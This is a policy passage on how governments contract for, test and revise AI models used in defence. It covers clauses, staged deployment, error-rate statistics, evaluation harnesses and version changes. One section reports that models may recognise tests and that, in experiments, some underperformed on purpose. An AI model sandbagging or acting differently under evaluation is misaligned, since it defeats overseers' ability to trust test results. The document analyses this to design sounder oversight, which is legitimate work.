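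GSA first took a similar approach, then softened it. Its June 2026 draft of a standard AI clause would have required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and neutral. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final version, issued on 28 September, requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. A supplier could meet that standard and still deliver a model that spoils one summary in ten.

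GSA was probably right to retreat. No current language model is always truthful, so a strict duty would have put every supplier in breach from the first day, and the government could then have chosen which of them to pursue. EPIC, a privacy group, objected to an earlier draft for similar reasons, arguing that undefined standards would let officials decide for themselves who complied and could push developers to alter their models to suit an administration's politics. A measured threshold protects the supplier from these risks and also protects the buyer from bad summaries.

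"Any lawful use" terms instead limit the supplier's control over the buyer, by letting the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. Hegseth's January memo gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put such terms into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, interprets this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* as covering the safeguards inside a model as well as the wording of the contract.

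GSA tried something similar for civilian agencies. Its first draft of the clause, in March 2026, would have barred contractors from refusing to produce outputs because of company policy, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose. By June, GSA had changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding the data within them.

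An "any lawful use" clause permits the intelligence staff to summarise reports about nerve agents, but it does not oblige the supplier to provide a model that does this well. Tillipman notes that it also leaves open what happens if the supplier's safeguards block a lawful request. For the summariser, the performance clause above covers such refusals, because an empty summary is a critical error whatever caused it. The disputed draft wording for OpenAI, "minimal refusal rates", would have settled much less, because it gave no number and no list of requests to measure against.

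OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows how hard some behaviour clauses are to check. The disclosed terms allow any lawful use and refer to existing law and policy on surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman objects to "intentionally", because the system could produce information about particular Americans as a by-product of a broader task. The word also makes the clause hard to inspect, because even complete logs would show what users asked for and received, but usually not what they intended.

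OpenAI has said that its main protection is technical. It runs the model only in the cloud and controls the filters and monitoring, which it can update. This control may stop a forbidden use as somebody attempts it, which no contract term can do. But each filter update creates a new model version, so the same control lets OpenAI change the system after the government has tested it. The contract should therefore require notice of filter updates and time to test them, except in emergencies.

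### Evidence the buyer can inspect and keep

M-26-04 requires agencies to ask in every solicitation for the acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarizes things like training, known risks and benchmark scores. Agencies can also ask about filters, bias tests, training done abroad, any changes a reseller has made, and the system prompts that govern what the model does when information is incomplete or contradictory. The intelligence staff should ask for those prompts, because they could determine whether contradictions show up in the summaries.

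OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. This barely hinders testing, because staff could not determine the model's reliability from its weights anyway. A bigger weakness is that disclosures describe one version at one time, and OMB only tells agencies to consider asking for updates when the supplier adds something new. OMB also concedes that an agency buying through a reseller or integrator will get only the information the developer is willing to pass on.

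A model card doesn't give a government the right to test a system later or roll it back, so the contract needs to. GSA's final clause is a useful checklist, but it applies only to GSA's own procurements, so a military headquarters might have to copy the terms it wants into its own contracts. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its own acquisition rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. A class deviation stays in force until the agency rescinds it or writes it into the regulation (GSA, 2026). The clause became mandatory for new solicitations on 19 October.

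| Right | What the staff will need it for | Nearest term in GSA's final clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | Finding out which version wrote a bad summary, and from which reports | An audit trail, and a summary of the steps the system records |
| Notice of changes | Testing a new version before the switch | 30 days before a contractor adds or replaces a model; 7 days for changes that degrade performance |
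| Retained versions | Going back if the new version is worse | Best efforts to provide the successor of a retired model |
| Evaluation access | Running its own tests at any time | Automated government assessments of truthfulness, safety and other factors |
| Data export | Keeping evidence and moving to another supplier | Export in open or standard machine-readable formats |

MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that if a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents, the contractor must offer a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail that other software can read. However, GSA left metadata and logs out of its definition of "Data Outputs", as Mondaq notes, so the ownership and export rights that come with government data may not extend to them. The staff can avoid this problem by keeping its own log of the input reports, the version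 and prompt, the resulting summary, and any analyst corrections. At 40 summaries a day, this would take up hardly any storage.

The notice periods depend on what counts as a change. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists adding or replacing a model as an example of a "material change" that requires 30 days' written notice. That is enough time for the 100 hours of checking the intelligence staff need, as long as they can use the new version during that time. But a supplier may not regard a new system prompt or a stricter filter as replacing the model.

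The seven-day notice covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the supplier tightened its chemical weapons filter, it might not send a notice, because it would be strengthening a safeguard and might not know that the headquarters had begun to get empty summaries. The staff should therefore require notice of any change to weights, system prompt, filters or settings, and decide themselves which changes to test.

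The clause gives less protection when the developer retires a model that another company resells. The contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, so if the developer gives two weeks' warning, the staff may have only one week left. The contractor must then make best efforts to provide the successor, but staff who want to roll back need the old model. GSA's March draft had a section on access to the old and new models at the same time. A buyer could borrow the idea and require the supplier to keep the last accepted version running, with the same prompt, filters and settings, for perhaps 90 days after each switch. If the government holds its own copy on a classified network, it needs a licence to keep running the old version.

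The duty to delete data can also make it harder to compare the next supplier's model with the old one. At the end of a contract, the contractor must destroy government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects secrecy, but staff who forget to export the material first will lose the evidence they need for the comparison.

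The clause does not apply if the language model is only "incidental or ancillary" to the product, unless the contracting officer keeps it. If the summariser is a new button in software that the headquarters already owns, the supplier may argue that it is incidental. According to GAO, GSA itself once bought maintenance-tracking software whose vendor added a chatbot that nobody had specified. FedScoop reports that the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which the contracting officer could cite in response to the supplier.

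The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had trouble because its contracts for two AI systems lacked certain rights. Because it was short of time, it used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool that helps communities write disaster plans. Officials told GAO that the contract did not let them require the vendor to do any testing after the award. For another system, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, FEMA had not obtained the rights it needed to share the model's outputs with state and federal partners. Both contracts lacked these rights when they were awarded, and the vendors had little reason to grant more afterwards.

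### Britain's directive and its standard conditions

In its written policy, the British Ministry of Defence asks for more than the Americans do. Its AI directive, JSP 936, calls for continuing assurance whenever somebody modifies a model, and for the ministry to consider in its contracts access to data, algorithms and the resulting models throughout their life. Under the directive, the ministry should also keep enough freedom to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI it buys. OMB, by contrast, discourages agencies from asking for model weights.

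The UK Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions, known as DEFCONs, have not kept up with its AI directive, JSP 936. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by Di Cooke for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the two. The conditions on intellectual property and technical data were developed for patents, designs and technical documentation, not for training data, model weights or configuration files. JSP 936 also requires the ministry to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but the standard conditions don't specify a number of checks a month. Project teams therefore have to negotiate these terms themselves, often quickly, because the ministry has put AI purchases through a three-month fast-track process since April 2026.

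CSIS proposes standard clauses that would require suppliers to place weights, training data and configuration files in escrow with a neutral third party, so that the ministry could recover them if a supplier failed or refused access. Suppliers would also have to give minimum notice before withdrawing or materially changing a service, and name a successor in advance. Contracts would distinguish routine updates, which get a quick requalification, from material changes such as a new architecture or a new operational domain. They would also set the conditions that trigger a decision on retraining and specify who makes it.

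Most of this would help the British equivalent of the intelligence staff. A routine update can break a task just as a material one can, so even the quick route should include the reliability ratings test. Escrow is the least realistic proposal for a frontier model, because the weights are the developer's most valuable asset, Britain is one customer among many, and the ministry would need a lot of computing power and skilled staff to run the model it recovered. A small British firm that built a model specially for the ministry would be much more likely to agree to escrow.

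### What follows a breach

The Pentagon templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to violate the principles, according to MeriTalk. In those three weeks, the summariser produces 840 more summaries. If it omits the reliability rating from one in a hundred, about eight more faulty summaries will reach the commander before the supplier has to reply, and a fix may take longer. Three weeks seems reasonable for a dispute about political bias but too long for a fault in a morning briefing.

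The staff therefore also needs the right to stop using the model at once. Under GSA's clause, the government can suspend use of a model at any time. This is stronger than the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the supplier resolved the performance issues. But suspension leaves the commander without summaries unless the staff can produce them another way.

Termination for default, in which the government ends the contract because the supplier failed to perform, is the heaviest sanction. It is worse for the supplier than termination for convenience, which requires no allegation of fault. OMB tells agencies to label the disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. But a supplier that tries hard to stop the model dropping ratings, and fails, has not refused, so the contract needs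 a separate term for repeated failure, whatever the supplier's effort.

GSA has also limited what a supplier can lose. The June draft required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the supplier would pay at most $500,000 and the agency would pay the rest.

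For the headquarters, smaller and faster remedies would probably work better than any of these. If a monthly check finds more critical errors than the threshold allows, the supplier could have 24 hours to restore the last accepted version, and receive no fee until it does. After a second failure within six months, the headquarters could end the contract without penalty and get help exporting its data. The lost fees may be tiny, because a service that charges by the token earns little from 40 summaries a day, so the headquarters would rely mainly on the supplier's duty to restore the old version.

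These terms matter more under an other transaction agreement, the type the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards. The Contract Disputes Act sets out how the two sides of an ordinary contract resolve a disagreement, but Tillipman notes that it does not cover other transaction agreements. Those agreements have a dispute procedure, grounds for termination and remedies only if the two sides negotiated them.

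### Lessons that nobody wrote down

Better clauses would spread faster if agencies told each other which ones had worked. OMB's M-25-22 calls for GSA to develop an online repository for this purpose. GAO examined 13 AI purchases, comprising 44 contracts and agreements, at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. It found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons. Officials said this was because their agencies' policies did not require it.

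The omissions had consequences. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a system that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Nobody recorded what had gone wrong, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. FEMA's staff noticed that the damage-assessment model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor by a year. FEMA has since retired the system.

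GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they cannot show how common these failures are across government. The contracts run from 2018 to February 2025, before the large frontier-model awards, and most of the systems were narrower kinds of AI. Still, officials at every agency GAO studied said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that vetted contract terms would help. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons and submit them to the repository.

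A clause library would suit the intelligence staff, since other headquarters presumably also need summaries that keep their reliability ratings. Entries would be more useful if they included test results as well as the wording. A threshold of one critical error in 200 is much more useful to the next buyer if the entry also lists which models met it, how long the test took and what the supplier charged to accept the threshold.

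### Contracts in place of law

Tillipman thinks contracts are used to settle too much about military AI. She objects to "regulation by contract", in which the rules come from deals between the government and individual companies. Unlike a statute, a contract binds only those who sign it and doesn't go through public debate. Within days of signing its deal, OpenAI announced on social media that it was changing the surveillance terms because employees and customers were angry.

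She also doubts that a supplier can enforce limits on the government. If the contract forbids unlawful surveillance, the government decides at the time what is lawful. A contractor that disagrees usually has to keep working and pursue a claim afterwards, mostly for money. It might have a right to terminate, but it could use that right only after the event, and in wartime it may not be able to use it at all. She cites a report that if Anthropic tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it running until there was a replacement. She concludes that Congress and the courts need to resolve the questions about surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight.

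One reply is that governments can use their purchasing power now, while legislation may take years. GSA's experience offers some evidence for this, since it took about seven and a half months to go from a first draft to a clause in force. Congress legislated on AI testing in the fiscal 2026 defence act, but the department then missed the deadlines. An agency can also adapt a contract term to a single use, whereas a statute is unlikely to specify how often a summary may lose its reliability rating.

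But purchasing isn't always faster than legislation. The Pentagon's contract templates came almost 15 months after the executive order on "woke AI", while the fiscal 2026 defence act took about five months to get from the armed services committees to the president's signature. The government's bargaining power is also limited. After criticism from industry, GSA dropped a ban on foreign AI components and replaced a duty to be truthful with a duty to make reasonable efforts. But it kept the right to suspend a model and the rule that its clause overrides the supplier's commercial terms.

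How well a contract term works depends mostly on who has a reason to enforce it. The intelligence staff wants good summaries, so it will enforce an accuracy threshold against the supplier. Nobody at the Defense Department has the same motive to enforce a limit on the department's own surveillance, and the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and will probably never see it. Tillipman is therefore right about the subjects she chose, but her argument is much weaker for performance thresholds, notice periods and export rights, because a breach of those terms harms the government itself.

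Laws and contracts also depend on each other. If Congress required independent audits of military AI, the auditors would need logs, which the government would have only if its contracts had secured them. A statute could also stop the department from dropping good clauses to speed up a purchase. The Pentagon's templates are internal guidance, so the Barrier Removal Board could perhaps waive them for that reason, although M-26-04 would still apply to the systems it covers.

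M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. If it lapses, clauses already signed will still bind suppliers until their contracts end, but agencies will no longer have to ask for them in new contracts.

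## Testing in stages before and during deployment

A threshold in a contract protects the buyer only if somebody measures the model against it. The Defense Department divides testing into developmental and operational stages. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing checks whether a system complies with its contract, and operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it.

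Both kinds of testing reveal less about a general-purpose model than about a radar. In developmental testing, the intelligence staff can run the summariser on thousands of old reports, count the mistakes and repeat any case that looks odd. But the result holds only for the version, prompt and task they tested. Testers can work through all of a radar's functions because the list is fixed, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. A model that passed a test on summarising reports may still be bad at translating them.

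Operational testing can show what people do with a system's output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* gives an example from Air Combat Evolution, a Pentagon research program on software that flies in air combat. Expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Simulations without pilots could not have revealed this. But operational tests produce few cases, and testers can't schedule a real crisis. A fault that appears in one summary out of 1,000 has about a 75% chance of not appearing during a week of live use.

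### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), an October 2025 paper from Apollo Research, proposes a way to build testing into procurement. Apollo evaluates frontier models for deceptive behaviour, and the paper is mainly about models that hide what they are doing, but its procurement design would work just as well for missing reliability ratings.

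Before testing, the agency sets out in a plan the failure rates it will accept, which tests it will run and how many, and what access to the model those tests need. The plan goes into the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, a document the department already uses, and the agency compares the results with it after testing. Without such a plan, an office that badly wants the model can find reasons to dismiss failures, such as two spoiled summaries.

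Under the proposal, only models that pass developmental testing go on to operational testing. Operational testing starts with unclassified information and low-stakes work, such as document automation, and gradually moves to more sensitive information and higher-stakes work. If the model does something worrying, testers save the material it was working on and return to developmental testing, where they can run thousands of simulations from the same point.

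The proposal would give suppliers a financial reason to meet the limits on failure rates. A prototype project can lead directly to a production agreement only if it meets the success metrics in its agreement. Pistillo and Stix would include acceptable failure rates in those metrics, so a supplier whose model exceeded those rates would not get the production award. The two-year window for the 2025 awards closes in about mid-2027, so any production decisions should come by then.

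However, the department can now avoid this. *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings* (Burkhart, McAdams and Beard, 2026) explains that a recent change in the law lets the government award a production agreement directly from a commercial solutions opening, a type of competitive call for commercial products. The supplier then has no prototype metrics to meet before production. The agency could still make payment depend on a test, but it would have less bargaining power once it had chosen the supplier.

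### Offline tests and the number of summaries

The summariser should go through four stages: offline tests, shadow use beside the analysts, use by a limited group, and wide use. In a staged deployment like this, users, permissions and stakes increase gradually, and moving to each new stage depends on evidence from the previous one.

In offline testing, the model summarises old reports and only the test team sees the results. The staff's contract allows critical errors in no more than one summary in 200. Suppose the team checks *n* summaries and finds no critical errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. So if the team finds no critical errors in 600 summaries, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200. To show a rate below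 one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 summaries without a critical error.

"95% confidence" means that a model right at the limit would pass such a test only 5% of the time, not that a model that passed has a 95% chance of being within the limit. The 5% applies to each attempt, so a supplier that can take the test 14 times has a better-than-even chance of getting a borderline model through.

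If the team does find errors, it needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion:

| Critical errors found | Summaries needed to show under 1 in 200 | Summaries needed to show under 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 7,750 |

The contract provides 1,000 test summaries, so a model can make at most one critical error and still pass. A model with a true critical error rate of one in 1,000, a fifth of what the contract allows, would still fail about 26% of the time. With 3,000 summaries, the team could allow eight errors, and the same model would almost always pass. A supplier that is confident in its model therefore has a reason to help pay for a bigger test.

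This assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true. Test designers often write several variants of one scenario, such as by changing the names and places. If the model fails on one variant, it will probably fail on others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so ten variants give about as much information as two independent cases, and the team needs about 16,500 cases where 3,000 independent ones would do. The formula comes from survey averages, so it is only a rough guide when failures are very rare.

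The staff's own test has the same problem. Its 1,000 summaries come from 25 nights, and the 40 from any one night share events, sources and report formats. Even a correlation of 0.05 between summaries from the same night gives a design effect of about 3, which makes the 1,000 equivalent to roughly 340 independent summaries. A test with no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about one in 110, while the contract requires one in 200. Checking eight summaries from each of 125 nights would make the 1,000 equivalent to about 740 independent ones, enough to meet the requirement if there are no errors. However, a single error would then fail the test, so the supplier's risk goes up again.

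### From shadow use to the commander

In shadow use, the model summarizes the night's reports while the analysts write their own summaries as usual. The commander sees only the analysts' summaries. In the morning, a colleague grades both sets, preferably without knowing which ones the model wrote.

The 600 summaries from shadow use cover only 15 nights of events, so they are weak evidence about rare errors. Shadow use is better for finding kinds of error that the old reports did not reveal, such as the model overlooking reliability ratings in a new allied report format. The team should return the model to offline tests after one such error, even if the overall error rate looks fine, because the error shows that the test set was incomplete. The team can then rerun that night's reports several hundred times to see how often the error occurs.

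Shadow use also shows how well people do the same task, for comparison. Kane and Chaudhry give the most recent public numbers for Maven. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Without the analysts' figure, it would be hard to judge whether 60% was good. The numbers date from 2024 and concern objects in images, so they are little guide to how a language model would perform in 2026.

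Next, the summaries go to a few real users, perhaps six planners who work on supply routes and can open the original reports. Staff can test how well the planners and the model work together by planting faults in an exercise. Suppose the staff remove the reliability rating from 20 summaries and the planners notice 14 of the omissions. If the model makes a critical error in one summary in 200 and the planners miss 30% of those errors, about one summary in 670 will contain a critical error that they miss. If a month of good summaries makes the planners trust the model so much that they notice only four faults in 20, the rate rises to one in 250, even though the model has not changed.

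| Stage | Who uses the output | Evidence that opens the next stage | Result that sends the model back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Nobody | No critical errors in 1,000 summaries from 125 nights | A critical error, or too many missed contradictions |
| Shadow use | Nobody, though analysts grade it | 15 nights with no more critical errors than the analysts make | A kind of error that the offline tests did not cover |
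| Limited users | Six planners | A month in which planners save time and catch most planted faults | Planners stop opening the original reports, or act on a faulty summary |
| Wide use | The commander and the whole staff | None, but random checks continue | An error rate above the contract's limit |

The numbers are illustrative, and another staff might reasonably choose different ones. Wide use here covers only using these summaries for the morning briefing. If somebody wants to select targets from them, the stakes are higher, and the model should go back to shadow use with a stricter limit. A new version of the model needs to be tested again, though perhaps not with every test.

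### What fits into 30 days

Hegseth wants the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The analysts marked the right answers for the offline test in advance, so checking a summary might take ten minutes, half the earlier estimate. At that rate, three analysts can check 1,000 summaries in about ten days. Fifteen nights of shadow use then last until day 25, and the six planners can start on day 26. By day 30 the planners have seen 200 summaries, far too few to justify giving the model to everyone.

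The 30 days are enough for a serious test and a small deployment, but not for wide use. A small deployment may satisfy the memo, which does not require every unit to switch.

A stricter limit would not fit the schedule. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the three analysts would need a little over four weeks for the offline test alone. The 16,500 related cases would take them 23 weeks. Software can do some of this work. It can easily check whether a rating in the report also appears in the summary, but it is much less reliable at spotting a statement that no report supports.

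The schedule also optimistically assumes that the model reaches the secret network on day one. The staff could save time by first testing the public version on unclassified reports, much as Pistillo and Stix recommend, or by asking the supplier for access before release. Britain's fast track for buying software and AI allows three months, down from an average of 6.5 years for earlier purchases, according to CSIS. All four stages would just fit into that period if the paperwork took up little of it.

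### Shared testing systems in America and Britain

Few headquarters can build all this themselves. On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited companies to propose a shared system called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes its two parts, a harness and a set of benchmarks. The harness connects to a model, runs the tests, scores the answers and reports the results. The benchmarks are the tests themselves, for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

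The test harness the Pentagon wants has to run on disconnected networks, simulate poor connections and automatically attack the model with hostile prompts. Officials also want it to test "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone" (notice quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). It should not systematically favor any vendor or type of model.

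ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models to set a baseline. The baseline is sensible because a supplier's model that gets 95% of summaries right is much less impressive if a free open model gets 93%.

As described, this is close to what the intelligence staff needs. Companies had until 24 March to respond, but neither agency appears to have announced a winner or published results since.

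The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025) describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry developed it with Advai, a British testing company, and aimed to have it running by March 2026. Models that do well in the Arena go on to fuller testing before deployment.

*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), Advai's own account, explains that suppliers submit trained models through a common interface and that every model undergoes the same tests. It also claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. Advai sells the service and gives no data to support the claim.

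The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice*, published on 3 September 2026, describes a real purchase using the Arena. The ministry wanted computer vision for drone swarms and planned to judge suppliers on both their models' performance and their written proposals. Stage 1 was due to run from 16 September to 11 October on a dataset the ministry supplied. Suppliers who passed would spend the rest of October working with military users on more representative data, and the winners would continue in early 2027.

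The tests follow a similar order to the summariser's, with fixed data first and users later. But finding objects in images is easier to score than summarising, because a tank is either in the picture or not. The ministry doesn't appear to have published any scores, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the Arena picks better models than the old method did. It is also unclear whether a large frontier developer would submit its model to the same process as a small British firm.

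### Benchmarks, missions and models that recognise a test

Critics of benchmarks say that high scores often don't predict how well a system will perform on the mission. Fawcett points out that developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it reliable in practice. The Federation of American Scientists wants tests specific to each theatre and task, including tests of performance under stress and susceptibility to manipulation.

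The critics are right about general benchmarks. A public test of medical or legal questions doesn't check whether a model preserves the words "unconfirmed, single source". The objection is weaker against the staff's own test, which uses real past reports and counts the errors that matter to the commander. But if a war starts in a region those reports never covered, the offline result loses much of its value, and the staff should go back to shadow use for a while.

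A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Pistillo and Stix cite four publications from 2025, including Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on models' growing awareness of being evaluated. In controlled experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, in some cases after researchers gave them a goal that conflicted with what their users wanted. None of this shows that a model rates reliability more carefully when it recognises a test. If one did, adding test cases would not solve the problem, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the model treats test cases and real ones alike. Unrealistic tests similarly hid the faults of the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo until wartime.

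The best protection is to make the test look like ordinary work. Offline tests can do this by using real reports, the same system prompt as in live use and the usual number of documents, with no invented country names. Shadow use is more realistic because the model receives exactly what it would in live use, and nothing in the reports reveals that the commander will not read the result. This works for a summariser, but less well for a model that takes actions, such as sending messages or moving files, because testers usually have to block or fake the consequences, and the model may detect this.

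The staff can also compare error rates in tests with those in live use, but only a large difference will show up quickly. Suppose the model spoils one summary in 200 when it recognises a test and one in 100 when it doesn't. The staff would need roughly 4,700 summaries from tests and as many from live use to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the live ones would take almost four months to collect.

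### Who should test

The supplier knows the model best and can test it before release, before the 30-day clock starts. It can also run far more tests than a headquarters can. But it wants to sell the model, and it can't see the classified reports. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks, an approach they call "rent-a-bench", and doesn't own the methods or equipment needed to check them.

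The Defense Department has the reports and knows which errors are dangerous. Its main shortage is staff, especially since Hegseth cut the operational test office. The Federation of American Scientists proposes doubling a $10 million budget for testing and research so that the department can develop more of its own benchmarks. The extra $10 million equals 5% of the ceiling on one of the 2025 awards, which is cheap if it prevents even one bad purchase. Some small efforts have already begun. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Army is paying for a prototype called GUARD, which is meant to detect unpredictable AI behaviour.

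Buyers are not neutral either. A program office that has spent a year on a purchase wants it to succeed.

An independent institute has less reason to favour the product and can serve many buyers at once. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train for the test. But an institute will mostly test general abilities, and a developer can refuse to give it access if access is voluntary.

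Outside critics can also be independent, but they have less information. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues from public evaluation results that the four companies' commercial models would probably miss the usual defence thresholds for critical military work. She may well be right, but only tests on military tasks could settle the question, and the department has not published any.

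A sensible division of testing would give the supplier, an institute and the buyer the parts each does best. The supplier runs its own tests and hands over the results, including the failures. The institute checks once, for all buyers, for general weaknesses such as invented facts and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The buyer tests the model on its own task, and somebody outside the program office decides whether the model has passed.

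Headquarters with the same task could also share the offline test, which takes about 170 hours of checking. If 20 headquarters used the same summariser with the same prompt, sharing the test would save them more than 3,000 hours in total for every new version. Because their reports differ, each would still have to run its own shadow stage, which takes about 200 hours of checking.

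## Revising a model already in use

The supplier may replace a version after the headquarters has tested it and begun to rely on it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper counterpart to its flagship model Astra, a week after releasing it. The intelligence staff's offline test alone takes longer, about ten days.

A revision is any change to a system the buyer has already accepted, whoever makes the change. Most revisions create a new model version because they alter the weights, system prompt, filters or settings. Tools and permissions are also settings, but they need separate treatment because they determine what a model can do besides write text. A change of mission is also a revision, even though the version stays the same, because the buyer accepted the model for particular work.

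| What changes | Who can change it | Would the staff notice? | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who can fine-tune the model | Yes on a classified network, where somebody has to install them; not always on a hosted service | All offline tests and shadow use, then a shorter trial with the planners |
| System prompt | The developer, an integrator or the headquarters | Only if they can read the full prompt | All offline tests, plus shadow use if the results differ |
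| Filters | The developer or the cloud host | A stricter filter produces empty summaries; a looser one may leave no sign | Reports on the filtered topic, past failures and 100 ordinary summaries |
| Tools or permissions | The headquarters' administrators, an integrator, or a developer adding a feature | Usually, unless the new feature is on by default | New tests of every action the model can now take |
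| Mission | The headquarters, often one user at a time | Only if users mention it | Offline tests for the new mission, then all later stages |

New weights need the most testing because they can affect everything the model does. GPT-6.1 Sol was better than GPT-6 Sol on most measures Artificial Analysis reported, but it used roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens. If the summariser previously ran from 03:30 to 05:10, 30% more text at the same speed would make it finish at 05:40, ten minutes after the contract's deadline. The staff could easily miss the delay if they graded only the summaries.

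A change of mission is the easiest change to overlook. If a targeting officer starts choosing targets from summaries written for the morning briefing, the supplier will not know and the logs will show the same version as before. Only the headquarters can prevent this, for example by listing the approved uses on the page where people open the summaries.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

An edit to a system prompt can be a major revision even if it takes only minutes, because the prompt affects every answer. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Similarly, the M16 rifle became less reliable after the Army changed the powder in its ammunition.

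Grok's antisemitic outbursts in July 2025 followed a change of this kind. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said it updated code that supplied the public chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the update brought back instructions the company had retired. These instructions stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also attributes the problem to the instructions, but thinks the change was less accidental. She says the Grok team changed the system prompt to nudge the model towards a particular view.

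A buyer who tracked only the model's name would have seen no change. If the same thing happened to a hosted summariser at 11 p.m. local time, it would write all 40 of that night's summaries under the wrong instructions. The supplier might fix the instructions the next afternoon, and a monthly check would probably miss the error.

xAI had already tried to control changes to the prompt. Earlier in 2025, it blamed an unauthorized edit for Grok's habit of bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. It then restricted which employees could edit the prompt and promised to publish it, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Users had spotted that edit before the company did, as they had with another one in February. The restrictions did not prevent the July failure, which came through a code update. A published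 prompt is also of limited use to a buyer if other code can add instructions to it. The staff need a record of everything the model receives, including text that other software inserts.

### How a better average hides a regression

After a revision, the staff can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results pair by pair. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks is to write one summary, and a summary passes if it has no critical or serious errors:

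| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 |

The old version passes 900 tasks and the new one passes 930, a gain of three percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether this could be luck. It ignores the 910 tasks on which the versions agree, and looks at the 60 that the new version fixed and the 30 that it broke. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 90 tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

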